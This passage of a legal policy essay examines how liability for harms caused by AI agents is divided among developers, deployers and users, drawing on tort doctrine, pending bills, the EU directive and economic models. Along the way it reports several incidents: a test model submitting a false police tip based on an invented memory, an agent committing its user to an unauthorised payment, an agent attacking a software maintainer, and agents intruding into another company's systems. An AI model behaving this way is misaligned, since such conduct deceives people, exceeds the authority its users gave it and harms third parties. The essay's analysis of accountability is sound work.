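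- **Ascribed intention.** The model claimed a memory that it could not have had, so this looks more like a lie than an ordinary mistake. Anthropic could reply that the model was only filling in a sample form and did not mean to mislead anyone. Its written reasoning, if Anthropic kept it, might settle the point. Even if the model did mean to mislead, a prosecutor would need a further rule to attribute that intention to Anthropic.
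- **Objective standards.** This is the easiest way to find fault. A model that makes up tasks on random live websites will foreseeably submit made-up information, and Anthropic could have prohibited it from submitting forms or used copies of the pages.
- **Error rates.** A careful human website tester would almost never send the police a false tip, so the model fails that comparison. But it might pass a comparison with members of the public who use the form, if many of their tips are also worthless. Nothing in the idea of a baseline determines which group is the right one.
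- **Harm alone.** Anthropic would owe little or nothing, because the tip misled nobody.

The last result would change if detectives had read the tip and detained a man who lived on the street named in it. He would have lost his liberty, some wages and perhaps his peace of mind, the interests that negligence law protects least. A human informant who knowingly lied to the police could be liable to him, so if a court treated the model's tip as a lie, he might have a claim against Anthropic through vicarious liability. Under Ramakrishnan's proposals, he could take a negligence claim to a jury by showing what the model had written. Anthropic would then have to explain why it had ruled out making purchases but not submitting forms.

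He would first have to learn that an AI model had sent the tip. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs only on 28 September, and CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October. Until then, the police could not have known that the witness did not exist.

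## Dividing liability among developers, deployers and users

In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic had trained the model, written its instructions and chosen where to run it. When several companies share those roles, all three doctrines are harder to apply because each depends on control. A state is responsible for private groups it effectively controls, a superior for troops they can restrain, and an employer for workers whose methods it may direct. The developer, deployer and user of an AI agent each control only part of what it does. Eastland notes that few precedents establish who must pay, even when a rogue agent has clear victims.

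Command responsibility is the model least suited to shared control. International tribunals accept that several superiors can have effective control over the same troops, but prosecutors must prove that each defendant had enough control to prevent or punish the crimes, so three people who each have a third of the control may all be acquitted. Agency law, tort law and the law of state responsibility have better rules for sharing responsibility.

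### The borrowed-servant rule and dual employment

When an employer lends a worker to another business, the borrowed-servant rule can make the borrower the worker's employer for that job. The borrower is then vicariously liable instead of the lender for the worker's torts. The usual test is which business had the right to control the work that caused the injury.

In *Standard Oil v. Anderson* (1909), an oil company supplied a winch and its operator to a contractor loading a ship. The contractor's staff signaled when to hoist and lower, and the operator carelessly lowered a load that injured one of the contractor's workers. The US Supreme Court held the oil company liable because the signals only coordinated the work of two businesses and were not orders to a subordinate. A developer resembles the oil company if its customers merely send tasks to an agent that it runs. But many deployers have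 much more control than the contractor had, because they also write the agent's standing instructions, choose its tools and can stop it.

A court can hold more than one employer liable for the same worker's negligence. In *Viasystems v Thermal Transfer* (2005), a worker whom one firm had supplied to another crawled through ducting, broke a sprinkler pipe and flooded a factory. Supervisors from both firms could have stopped him. The English Court of Appeal held both firms vicariously liable and divided the damages equally.

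Dual employment suits an AI agent better because the developer and the deployer often both have real control. However, an equal split would be crude if one of them could have prevented the harm far more easily. The Restatement (Third) of Agency suggests placing liability for a lent employee on whichever employer was better able to prevent the injury. Both rules require a tort within the scope of employment, so if a court decides that software cannot commit a tort, the companies have no vicarious liability to share.

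### Joint and several liability, and Article 47

Joint and several liability lets a victim collect the full damages from any one of the parties liable for the same harm. The party that pays can then seek contribution, meaning repayment of the others' shares. Suppose an AI agent causes a hospital $10 million in losses, and a jury assigns 60 percent of the fault to the developer, 30 percent to the deployer and 10 percent to the user. The hospital can collect all $10 million from the developer, which can then claim $3 million from the deployer and $1 million from the user. If the user has no money, the other defendants bear the user's $1 million share, whereas the hospital would bear it if each party were liable only for its own share.

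Many US states have restricted this rule because it can make a company that was barely at fault pay everyone else's share. In California, each defendant pays only its own share of losses such as pain and suffering, but may still have to pay the victim's entire financial loss. The rule also applies only to parties that are already liable, so it does not help the hospital prove that anyone was careless.

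*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes using the record of an agent's instructions and actions to divide fault. In one example, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight, it agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. He had authorized the agent to contact people, but not to commit him to a large payment. The record would show when the agent departed from its task and whether it ever asked him to confirm. This is a sensible way to find the decisive step, but it depends on records that defendants usually hold.

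In international law, when several states are responsible for the same wrongful act, Article 47 of the Articles on State Responsibility allows an injured state to hold each of them responsible. The injured state cannot recover more in total than it lost, and a state that pays may have a claim against the others. Nauru relied on a similar principle before the International Court of Justice when it sued Australia alone over phosphate mining on the island, which Australia had governed jointly with Britain and New Zealand. The court allowed the case to go ahead in 1992.

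Article 47 would apply if two governments ran a hacking operation together and their AI agent shut down a foreign port. It would not apply if one government had failed to regulate the developer and another had used the agent, because those are separate wrongful acts. Each state would then answer for its own breach, although the court said in the Uganda case in 2022 that one actor may sometimes have to repair all the damage when several contributed to it. Article 47 does not cover companies. A state that paid more than its share would need the other states' consent to sue them before an international court.

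### Who could have prevented the harm most cheaply

None of these tools determines how to divide responsibility in the first place. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the Yale law professor Guido Calabresi argued for one influential principle, which places liability on the party that can avoid an accident most cheaply.

Suppose 400 hospitals use the same model, and a flaw in it causes $8 million of harm a year. The developer could fix the flaw for $1 million. Each hospital could instead install a filter for $50,000, but that would cost $20 million in total. The developer should therefore be liable. But if one hospital has carelessly given its agent access to the pharmacy's ordering account, that hospital should be liable, because it can remove the access in minutes, while the developer would have to inspect every customer's systems to find the mistake.

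| Cause of the harm | What the developer could do | What the deployer could do | What the user could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw in the model, such as obeying instructions hidden in web pages | Test for it, retrain the model, warn customers or withdraw it | Limit what the agent can reach | Very little, beyond reporting odd behavior |
| An unsafe configuration | Set safe defaults and explain the risks | Restrict accounts, require approval for risky steps and monitor the agent | Stop the agent if it misbehaves visibly |
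| A malicious user | Train the model to refuse, verify identities and watch for misuse | Screen customers and close suspicious accounts | Obey the law |
| A model used only inside the developer | Isolate it, monitor it and stop it | Nothing, because the developer is also the deployer | Nothing, for the same reason |

The developer is nearly always the party that can most easily prevent harm from a flaw in the model. Lawfare makes the same argument about producers of AI agents generally, on the ground that they choose the training data and safeguards. The main exception is a flaw that the developer has clearly disclosed and that a deployer can easily work around. A deployer that ignored such a warning should bear at least part of the loss.

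Deployers are usually responsible for unsafe configurations, even when the deployer is an individual. Yao describes an agent whose operator gave it broad freedom to contribute to software projects and write blog posts. After a maintainer rejected its code in February 2026, it reportedly published a personal attack on him. The operator could have prevented this by reading the agent's posts before publication. But a developer can sometimes prevent a common mistake more easily than deployers can, by changing a default. Requiring confirmation before any large payment would have stopped the Davos agreement, and would protect every other customer too.

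A malicious user can avoid the harm most easily, by not committing the crime, but may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay. The Institute for Law & AI told US senators that existing law would not do enough to deter malicious misuse of AI. So there is a good case for also holding the developer liable if it left out a reasonable safeguard. The Fulcrum, however, describes a federal policy framework that says developers should not be responsible when a third party misuses their tools. That would remove an incentive for developers to verify identities or monitor accounts, even where doing so was cheap.

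Ordinary negligence law is less protective of developers than this framework. A criminal's act does not automatically break the chain of causation if the defendant's conduct was negligent because it risked that crime. Ramakrishnan cites a 2008 Florida decision that a laboratory holding anthrax had a duty to guard against someone stealing it and using it to kill people. A developer could owe a similar duty to store a dangerous model carefully.

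When only the developer uses a model, there is almost nobody else to hold liable. In July, Hugging Face and the maker of the shared software could have secured their systems better, but neither knew about the test, whereas OpenAI only had to switch on its own monitor.

The cheapest-preventer principle has two weaknesses. A court may not know what each precaution would have cost, especially for a new kind of failure. And the safest arrangement sometimes requires several parties to take precautions. If developers always paid for all the harm, deployers would have less reason to restrict their agents. Contribution partly solves this because a developer that compensates the victim can recover a careless deployer's share from that deployer.

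### Open-weight models after release

Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model. An employer can instruct, supervise and dismiss a worker, but the developer has no such control over a copy on someone else's computer, so the analogy with an employer ends at release. The borrowed-servant rule does not help either, because it concerns a worker who normally returns to the lender, and a downloaded model never has to be returned.

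However, the developer still controlled the decision to release the model, and liability for that decision does not require continuing control. The main argument for such liability is that release is the last moment at which one identifiable company can protect everyone. Thousands of people may later run the model, some anonymously, and the risk that someone will remove its safeguards is well known. Before release, the developer can test how dangerous the model is without those safeguards. It can also start by offering access only through its own servers, and withhold the weights if serious problems appear.

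Ramakrishnan adds that exempting open releases from liability, or making claims over them hard to prove, rewards the riskier choice. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can keep records of a cyberattack that may help victims show which model the attacker used. If the attacker downloaded the model, victims may never be able to prove which one it was. Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability makes this problem worse than negligence does, because under negligence a jury can treat an unnecessary open release as careless in itself.

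The arguments against liability are also substantial. The attacker may have removed the safeguards, and the developer could argue that the attacker would otherwise have used another free model. Most importantly, open models benefit many people who pay the developer nothing. Suppose a model is worth $500 million a year to its users, earns its developer $20 million and enables $50 million of harm. If the developer had to pay for all the harm, it would not release the model, even though the benefits are much larger than the harm. Negligence law can take those benefits into account, which is one reason Ramakrishnan prefers it.

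Product liability law could also reach too many people. It generally covers everyone who sells or distributes a defective product commercially. Ramakrishnan warns that extending it to noncommercial releases could make a hobbyist who builds a free application on an open model liable for the model's own defects.

The better solution is to hold the developer liable for a careless release, but not for everything strangers later do with the model. A court would examine what the developer knew, what it had tested and whether a more gradual release would have kept most of the benefits. Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a model bill for US states, goes further by keeping the developer liable as the manufacturer unless it proves that someone else's substantial alteration caused the harm. This defense fails if the developer knew or should have known that the release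 would enable the alteration, so it would often not cover the removal of safeguards from downloaded weights.

### The AI LEAD Act, the CLAIM Act and the EU directive

American courts have not settled whether AI models are products. In a 2025 case that Ramakrishnan discusses, a federal trial court in Florida held that a chatbot was one. Two proposals in Congress would settle much of the question, and the European Union has already done so.

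| Law and status | Defendant | Standard of fault | Claimant | Covered harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act, section 101 (Senate bill, not enacted) | Developer | Negligence in design or warnings, breach of an express warranty, or strict liability for an unreasonably dangerous defect | US or state attorney general, individuals and classes of individuals | Physical injury, property damage, financial or reputational loss, serious distress |
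| AI LEAD Act, section 102 (same bill) | Deployer that substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it | Same as for a developer | Same | Same |
| CLAIM Act (House discussion draft, October 2026) | Developer | Strict liability | People harmed by AI agents, including third parties | Harm caused by AI agents |
| EU Product Liability Directive (in force; applies to products marketed or first used after 9 December 2026) | Manufacturer, including a software developer; sometimes an importer, distributor or company that modifies the product | Strict liability for a defect | Individuals | Death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to private property or data |

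Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in the U.S. Senate on 29 September 2025, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New federal legislation proposes product liability standards for AI systems*. The bill would place most liability on developers. A developer would be liable for harm caused by an unreasonably dangerous defect even if it had taken every possible precaution. The danger could come from reasonably foreseeable misuse. A claimant who alleges a defective design would usually have to prove that a reasonable alternative existed, but not if the design was manifestly unreasonable. A court could also infer a defect from the kind of incident that defects ordinarily cause.

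A deployer that uses the system as the developer intended is generally not liable under the bill, which leaves a gap for unsafe configurations. For example, a hospital that carelessly gave an approved agent too much access would probably not have substantially modified or intentionally misused it. Patients would have to sue the hospital under state negligence law, which the bill overrides only where the two conflict.

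Section 302 lets victims recover from the deployer when the developer is insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction. The deployer is then liable to the same extent as the developer would have been, and can claim the money back from the developer. A company that builds on a foreign developer's model would therefore have a reason to check whether that developer could pay. If the developer is in court and can pay, the judge must dismiss the deployer from the case unless it is liable for its own modification or misuse.

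The section on joint fault is confusingly drafted. It makes a developer and a deployer who both contributed to the harm "jointly and severally liable", but only for the portion each caused. Joint and several liability normally means that the victim can collect the whole amount from either defendant. If each defendant owed only its own portion, the victim would bear the share of any defendant that could not pay.

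The bill would also apply poorly to the July intrusion. Its strict liability and its test for defective design refer to the time of sale or distribution, and OpenAI had neither sold nor distributed its research model. OpenAI was also a deployer under the bill's definition, but it was using the model for its intended purpose. Hugging Face might have no claim under section 301, which does not list companies among those who can sue, although the bill defines a claimant as any person, including a corporation. Ramakrishnan identifies the same problem with requiring sale or distribution in product liability law generally. That law does not cover internal use or careless storage, because the developer has not sold or distributed anything, but negligence law covers both.

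Representative Lori Trahan's Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act focuses on agents. Targeted News Service carried her announcement of the discussion draft on 7 October 2026. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Stanciuc adds that developers would be liable even if they had taken reasonable care. Victims would therefore not have to prove carelessness, their hardest problem of proof, but a developer might also have to pay when a deployer's carelessness was the main cause, unless it could recover a contribution from the deployer. The Hawley-Murphy bill would cover both operators and developers, but only for hacking. That bill and the AI LEAD Act will each lapse if not passed before the new Congress meets.

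The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly treats software as a product. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive continues to cover older products. If a company builds a defective application on a defective model, the company can be liable as the application's manufacturer and the model's developer as the maker of a component. The injured person can collect the full damages from either. A malicious third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce the companies' liability if a defect also contributed. Judges can order defendants to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The defendant can rebut that presumption.

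The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A company that puts such software into a commercial product is still liable for the software's defects. It is unclear how far the exemption protects an AI company that gives away a model to attract customers to its other services. The directive gives businesses no claim, so a European company in Hugging Face's position would have to rely on other law.

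The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have helped claimants obtain evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, required courts to presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and it did so later that year. Claims against a careless deployer therefore still depend mainly on each member state's law.

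### Indemnities and terms of service

Even if a court makes the right party pay, a contract can shift the cost to another party through an indemnity, which is a promise to reimburse someone for a liability. If a developer must pay a hospital $10 million for harm caused by a flaw in its model, but the deployer has promised to indemnify it, the deployer ends up paying. The developer then has little financial reason to fix the flaw, as long as the deployer can afford to pay.

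Terms of service can have a similar effect by capping damages, disclaiming responsibility or requiring private arbitration. They bind only the parties that accepted them, so they could not have prevented Hugging Face from suing over the July intrusion. But they can prevent a deployer that has compensated a victim from recovering the developer's share. Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) reports that developers routinely use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies that have little ability to test or fix the model.

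Indemnities can also improve safety. A developer might reasonably require a deployer to pay for harm caused by switching off safeguards, since the deployer controls that decision. An indemnity is harder to justify for harm caused by a hidden flaw that only the developer could have found, particularly if a few developers offer similar terms and a small customer cannot negotiate.

The proposals limit these contracts to different degrees. Section 201 of the AI LEAD Act prohibits developers from including terms that waive a deployer's rights or unreasonably limit liability, and makes such terms unenforceable. It applies similar limits to the terms developers and deployers offer users. The bill does not expressly bar a deployer from promising to reimburse a developer, so a court might have to decide whether such a promise unreasonably limits the developer's liability. The EU directive prevents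 companies from excluding or limiting their liability to the injured person, but leaves them much more freedom to divide the cost among themselves.

The Future of Life Institute's model bill addresses this point most clearly, by invalidating any promise by a distributor or deployer to indemnify a frontier developer for liability under the bill, even a promise made after the harm occurred. A developer could still seek contribution from a deployer that had disabled its safeguards, but would have to prove the deployer's share in court.

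## How each regime changes what companies spend on safety

A developer that expects to pay for harm has a reason to spend money on preventing it, and an indemnity that shifts the cost to a customer weakens that reason. Economists have a standard model of this decision, which can compare strict liability, negligence, personal liability and state responsibility using the same numbers.

### The cost of precautions and the cost of accidents

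Let *x* be what a company spends on safety in a year, *p*(*x*) the chance of a serious accident that year, and *H* the size of the harm. The best level of spending minimizes the total expected cost:

*x* + *p*(*x*)*H*

In the model, each extra dollar spent on safety reduces the chance of harm by less than the previous one. At some point another dollar prevents less than a dollar of expected harm, and the company should stop adding to its safety spending there.

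Suppose a developer can spend nothing on safety, $10 million on basic testing, or $40 million on testing, containment and constant monitoring. An accident would cause $10 billion of harm.

| Safety spending | Chance of harm | Expected harm | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 2% | $200 million | $200 million |
| $10 million | 1% | $100 million | $110 million |
| $40 million | 0.4% | $40 million | $80 million |

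Spending $40 million is best, because the last $30 million prevents $60 million of expected harm. If the developer can pay for any harm it causes, strict liability and negligence both lead it to spend that amount. Under strict liability, it pays for both safety and harm, so it chooses the spending level that minimizes their combined cost. Under negligence, if courts require $40 million of care, it spends that much to avoid liability, and victims bear the remaining $40 million of expected harm.

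The rules differ more in how they affect the activity level, which is how much of a risky activity a company carries out. This was one of Lior's reasons for preferring strict liability. Suppose the activity earns the developer $60 million a year before safety costs and benefits nobody else. It should not go ahead, because its total expected cost is at least $80 million. A strictly liable developer would cancel it. Under negligence, the developer would spend $40 million on safety and keep $20 million, while victims would bear an expected loss of $40 million.

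### When the harm exceeds the company's assets

A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages a court could order. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed how this weakens both rules. A company with $4 billion treats a $10 billion judgment like a $4 billion one, since it loses everything in either case. It may therefore take too little care, and may also start an activity it should have avoided.

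The next table shows the developer's own expected costs, in millions of dollars, if it has less than the $10 billion it might owe. As before, courts applying negligence require $40 million of care.

| Assets and rule | Spend $0 | Spend $10 million | Spend $40 million | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 billion, strict liability | 80 | 50 | 56 | $10 million |
| $4 billion, negligence | 80 | 50 | 40 | $40 million |
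| $2 billion, strict liability | 40 | 30 | 48 | $10 million |
| $2 billion, negligence | 40 | 30 | 40 | $10 million |

If the developer has $4 billion in assets, raising its safety spending from $10 million to $40 million reduces its expected damages under strict liability from $40 million to $16 million. The increase costs $30 million and saves only $24 million, so it isn't worthwhile for the developer. Under negligence, the same increase removes the entire $40 million of expected damages, so the developer complies. If the developer has $2 billion in assets, its expected damages are only $20 million before the increase, so neither rule makes spending another $30 million worthwhile.

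In this example, the developer takes the best level of care under strict liability only if it has more than $5 billion, and under negligence only if it has more than $3 billion. With less than $1 billion, it spends nothing on safety under either rule. Strict liability also loses its advantage in controlling activity levels. A developer with $4 billion would carry out the $60 million activity under both rules, but less carefully under strict liability.

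The example also applies to developers worth far more than $4 billion, because only the proportions matter. If every figure were 100 times larger, the table would describe a $400 billion company, a $1 trillion catastrophe and a choice between $1 billion and $4 billion of safety spending. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) concludes that tort law cannot give a company a financial reason to take proper care against harm larger than its capitalization. That is slightly too pessimistic about negligence, which in the example gives the developer such a reason until the harm is more than about three times its assets.

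Negligence produces this result only if courts judge care accurately. If victims failed to prove carelessness in more than a quarter of the cases where the developer had underspent, the $4 billion developer would do better to spend only $10 million. If courts required only $10 million of care because most of the industry spent that much, even the richest developer would have no reason under negligence to spend more.

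The model also assumes that the developer is indifferent to risk and loses only the money it pays in damages. But a lawsuit can also hurt its reputation, and Ramakrishnan cites studies finding that this deters companies more than damages do. Shavell's model further assumes that safety spending does not reduce the money available to victims. According to *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, strict liability can produce more care than negligence when companies pay for care in money. The correction is tiny here because $40 million is 1 percent of $4 billion.

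Finally, the model assumes that the harm has a fixed size, but some precautions make an accident smaller without making it less likely. A strictly liable company gains nothing financially from these precautions if even the smaller accident would bankrupt it. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion that can release an AI model in two ways, each with a 1 percent chance of disaster. The disaster would cost $1 trillion in one case and $5 trillion in the other. Under strict liability, the developer has no financial reason to prefer the smaller disaster. Under negligence it might, because a jury could excuse it for choosing the safer release.

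Another of Ramakrishnan's examples shows a limit of negligence liability. A developer with $5 billion could cause $200 billion in harm. A basic safety program costs $10 million and leaves a 1 percent chance of harm, an advanced one costs $50 million and leaves 0.5 percent, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and leaves 0.1 percent. The basic program costs the developer at most $60 million, including expected damages, so it would pay $50 million to escape liability but not $200 million, even though the comprehensive program is by far the best for society. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt either of the stronger programs, but by these figures that is true only of the advanced one. A court would therefore get more safety from this developer by requiring the advanced program than by requiring the comprehensive one.

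Liability can also make a company more reckless after an accident. A developer that expects to lose everything in court may take new risks while the case is pending, hoping to earn enough to survive. Ramakrishnan calls this "gambling for resurrection" and fears that a developer in financial trouble would race to build more powerful AI.

Governments can also require companies to hold minimum assets or liability insurance. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) found that compulsory insurance tends to increase care only when insurers can observe how careful the company is.

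### Why punishing the AI system is not enough

Suppose the law made an AI agent the only defendant, and its developer gave it an account with $5 million. The developer could then lose at most $5 million in a judgment. With no safety spending, the developer's expected loss would be $100,000 a year, so it would not spend $10 million to reduce that loss.

A court could order the company to delete the model instead. If replacing the model would cost $3 billion, this threat would deter the company, but only because it would bear the loss. If the company could switch its customers to another model overnight, deletion would cost it little. Even if the threat changed how the agent behaved, that would not by itself increase spending on safety, because the agent does not set the company's safety budget.

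The same problem explains why companies answer for human employees. Arlen and Kraakman argue in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997) that most corporate liability would be unnecessary if employees were rational and could pay for all the harm they caused. A company can also often identify and discipline its employees more cheaply than the state can.

Shavell points out that moving liability to a principal helps only if the principal has assets and can control the agent. Moving it to a shell company would therefore achieve little.

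### Adding an executive or a state

Suppose an executive chooses the safety budget and bears 1 percent of the company's costs through pay and shares. Without a personal sanction, the executive prefers the same option as the company. A new law then punishes the executive if the company spends less than $40 million on safety and harm follows. Prosecutors succeed in half of such cases, and the executive would pay $200 million to avoid the punishment.

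If the company spends $10 million, the executive faces an expected sanction of $1 million (1 percent × 50 percent × $200 million). Raising the budget to $40 million removes that sanction and costs the executive at most $0.3 million, 1 percent of the extra $30 million. The executive therefore chooses $40 million, even if the company has only $2 billion.

This result holds as long as prosecutors succeed more than 15 percent of the time. But it assumes that the executive knows what care the law requires and cannot avoid punishment by staying ignorant or blaming a subordinate. It also depends on the executive having a small stake. A founder who bore 10 percent of the costs would pay $3 million for the extra safety, so an expected sanction of $1 million might not be enough to persuade them to fund it. The evidence on bankers suggests that personal exposure makes managers more cautious, though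 it does not show how much they would pay to avoid prison.

State responsibility gives companies a weaker incentive because it affects them only through their government. Suppose the developer's home state expects to pay 10 percent of any harm, since foreign claims are hard to bring and prove. Requiring $40 million of safety spending instead of $10 million would reduce the state's expected payments from $10 million to $4 million, saving it $6 million but costing its industry $30 million. A government that counts its industry's costs as its own would adopt the rule only if it expected to pay at least half of the harm.

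A government that considered only its own budget would adopt the rule, because the industry would pay for the safety measures. A government whose own citizens would suffer much of the harm might adopt it too. If the government enforced the rule, the developer would have to spend $40 million whatever its assets. Shavell notes two limits of such regulation. The regulator has to know which precautions to require, and a company that complies still does not pay for the remaining harm, so it may do too much of the activity.

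### When monitoring exposes the company

So far we have assumed that safety spending only reduces harm, but monitoring can also reveal who caused it. Arlen and Kraakman distinguish preventive measures, which make misconduct harder or less rewarding, from policing measures, which make it more likely to be detected and punished. For an AI company, an isolated test environment is mainly preventive, while keeping and checking records of what its agents did is also a policing measure.

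Arlen and Kraakman found that strict corporate liability can discourage policing. A company that monitors, investigates and reports will prevent some wrongs but also pay for more of those that still happen. In the following example, a developer's agents break into outsiders' computers and cause $20 million of harm each time.

| | No monitoring | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusions a year | 10 | 6 |
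| Total harm to outsiders | $200 million | $120 million |
| Share of intrusions traced to the developer | 20% | 80% |
| Expected damages under strict liability | $40 million | $96 million |
| Cost of monitoring | $0 | $5 million |
| Developer's total expected cost | $40 million | $101 million |

Monitoring costs $5 million and prevents $80 million of harm, but it leaves the developer $61 million worse off than doing nothing. This incentive to avoid monitoring would disappear if outsiders could trace every intrusion without the developer's help. It is strongest when victims cannot tell whose agent was responsible, as was the case for Hugging Face in July.

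A duty-based rule would make the developer liable only if it failed to monitor its agents or report what it found. The developer would pay $5 million for monitoring to avoid $40 million in damages, but it would have no financial reason to prevent the remaining six intrusions or to run fewer agents. Arlen and Kraakman think strict liability is better for both purposes, partly because a court does not have to work out which preventive measures suit the company.

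They therefore prefer a composite rule. Even a company that fulfilled all its duties would pay the harm divided by the probability of detection, which here is $25 million for each traced intrusion. Its expected payments would equal the full $120 million of harm, and monitoring would bring its total cost to $125 million. To make monitoring the less expensive choice, the rule would have to charge a developer that did not monitor more than $62.5 million for each traced intrusion.

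A court could calculate these amounts only by estimating how many intrusions nobody had traced. Arlen and Kraakman also mainly studied deliberate wrongs by human employees, but the incentive to avoid monitoring also applies with AI agents, because the records expose the company whether a person or an AI agent broke in. Arlen and Kraakman judged that the existing US rules that reduce fines for companies with compliance programs do not give companies the right incentives to monitor, investigate and report.

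### Weil's case for strict liability

In *The case for AI liability*, Weil (2025) argues that strict liability works even when experts disagree about how dangerous AI is. A regulator has to settle that question before it can choose a rule. Under strict liability, the company makes its own estimate and pays if it was too optimistic. The company also has a reason to take precautions that no regulator has thought of.

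Weil's main objection to negligence is that courts ask narrow questions. If an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have been safer. Weil expects courts to ask AI companies whether they used well-established safety techniques, but not whether they should have built the system at all. In the model, this resembles a court that requires only the customary $10 million of care. A developer that could pay for all the harm would then spend $10 million under negligence and $40 million under strict liability.

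Ramakrishnan replies that negligence can cover the decision to release a dangerous model. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use. A company can also be negligent while following industry custom. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) recounts a 1932 case in which a tugboat owner breached the duty of care by not having a working radio receiver on board. Most tugs had none, but a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. Weil's concern is therefore better understood as a prediction that courts will be cautious than as a claim about what negligence law allows.

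According to Ramakrishnan, Weil also worries that victims will struggle to prove that a skipped safety test would have prevented the harm. Ramakrishnan answers that courts often relax this requirement when the defendant was clearly careless. In one case, a captain did not turn back for a sailor last seen more than five hours before anyone noticed he was missing. The court awarded full damages, although nobody could show that a search would have saved him. Still, a victim of an AI agent cannot count on such leniency. In the example with $4 billion of assets, negligence stops working if more than a quarter of victims cannot prove their case.

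Courts could impose strict liability for frontier AI without new legislation if they classified it as an abnormally dangerous activity. An activity qualifies only if it is uncommon and poses a highly significant risk even when done with reasonable care. Weil argues that training frontier models is clearly uncommon because it requires so much computing power, but accepts that the second condition is open to dispute. Ramakrishnan expects dangerous models to become more common, and notes that courts have generally refused to apply this rule to companies that only sell or distribute dangerous items.

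Rhode Island Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped design, would impose a narrower form of strict liability. A developer would be liable if its AI system did something that would be a tort if a human did it, and if neither the user nor any company that had modified the system intended that conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. If a judge or jury would infer a state of mind from a human's conduct, they would presume the same of the system unless the developer rebutted the presumption. The victim would not have to identify a precaution the developer failed to take.

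Strict liability could also lead developers to withhold models whose benefits go mostly to the public. Weil and Shavell have both suggested subsidies to counter this. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change a developer's decision about a particular ability. The developer would still save money by training its model to refuse requests for code that is probably harmless but could help a hacker. A subsidy precise enough to prevent this would be very hard to administer.

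Weil's case for strict liability is strong if companies can pay damages and victims often cannot prove carelessness. Ramakrishnan's defense of negligence is stronger for a harm somewhat larger than a company's assets, provided that courts set a demanding standard and victims can prove that a company failed to meet it. Ramakrishnan adds that under negligence, a company's lawyers can tell its leaders that following the best safety practices may save it from bankruptcy.

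### Punitive damages for near-catastrophes

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, separately addresses the judgment-proof problem by recommending wider use of punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of the victim's loss. AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, describes the proposal as letting people sue AI companies for disasters that are "nearly catastrophic". If a smaller accident revealed the danger, a company would pay for having risked a catastrophe whose damages it could never afford.

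Suppose the strictly liable developer with $4 billion is five times as likely to have a smaller accident as a catastrophe, whatever it spends on safety. A catastrophe would leave $6 billion of harm uncompensated. If a court added $1.2 billion in punitive damages after each smaller accident, the developer's expected costs at the three levels of spending would be $200 million, $110 million and $80 million, excluding compensation for the smaller accidents. These equal the total costs in the first table, so the developer would choose to spend $40 million.

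The calculation works only if smaller accidents are common enough. If they were only as likely as the catastrophe, the punitive award would have to be $6 billion, more than the developer owns. The same precautions must also prevent both the smaller accidents and the catastrophe. A court would have to estimate the probability and size of a disaster that had not happened, and experts disagree widely about both.

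Existing US law would also have to change. Courts normally award punitive damages only for outrageous conduct, such as reckless indifference to other people's rights. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If a smaller accident caused $50 million of harm, a $1.2 billion award would be 24 times the compensation. A state legislature could drop the requirement of outrageous conduct, but it could not override the constitutional limit.

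Ordinary damages for the limited data that the agents took from Hugging Face in the July intrusion would probably be small for OpenAI. A court applying Weil's proposal would also consider how likely the same failures were to cause something far worse, which would be difficult to estimate but could lead to a larger award. The prospect of a large award could persuade a victim to sue when it would otherwise prefer to stay on good terms with the developer.

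### Liability and the disclosure of risks

Ramakrishnan warns that any form of liability can discourage a company from investigating its own risks, because victims can use its findings against it. Proof that the company knew of a danger can also lead to punitive damages. Makers of other dangerous products have the same incentive, but regulators often require them to test and disclose. Ramakrishnan thinks the problem is especially serious for frontier AI because developers have so much of the expertise needed to discover new risks.

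Strict liability only partly removes a company's incentive to avoid studying risks, because proof that it knew of a risk could still increase the damages. Evidence that its system caused the harm would also hurt the company more, because care would no longer be a defense. Weil's proposal could strengthen the incentive if courts used a company's own risk estimates to calculate punitive damages. A developer that had estimated a 1 percent chance of catastrophe might then owe far more than one that had never made an estimate.

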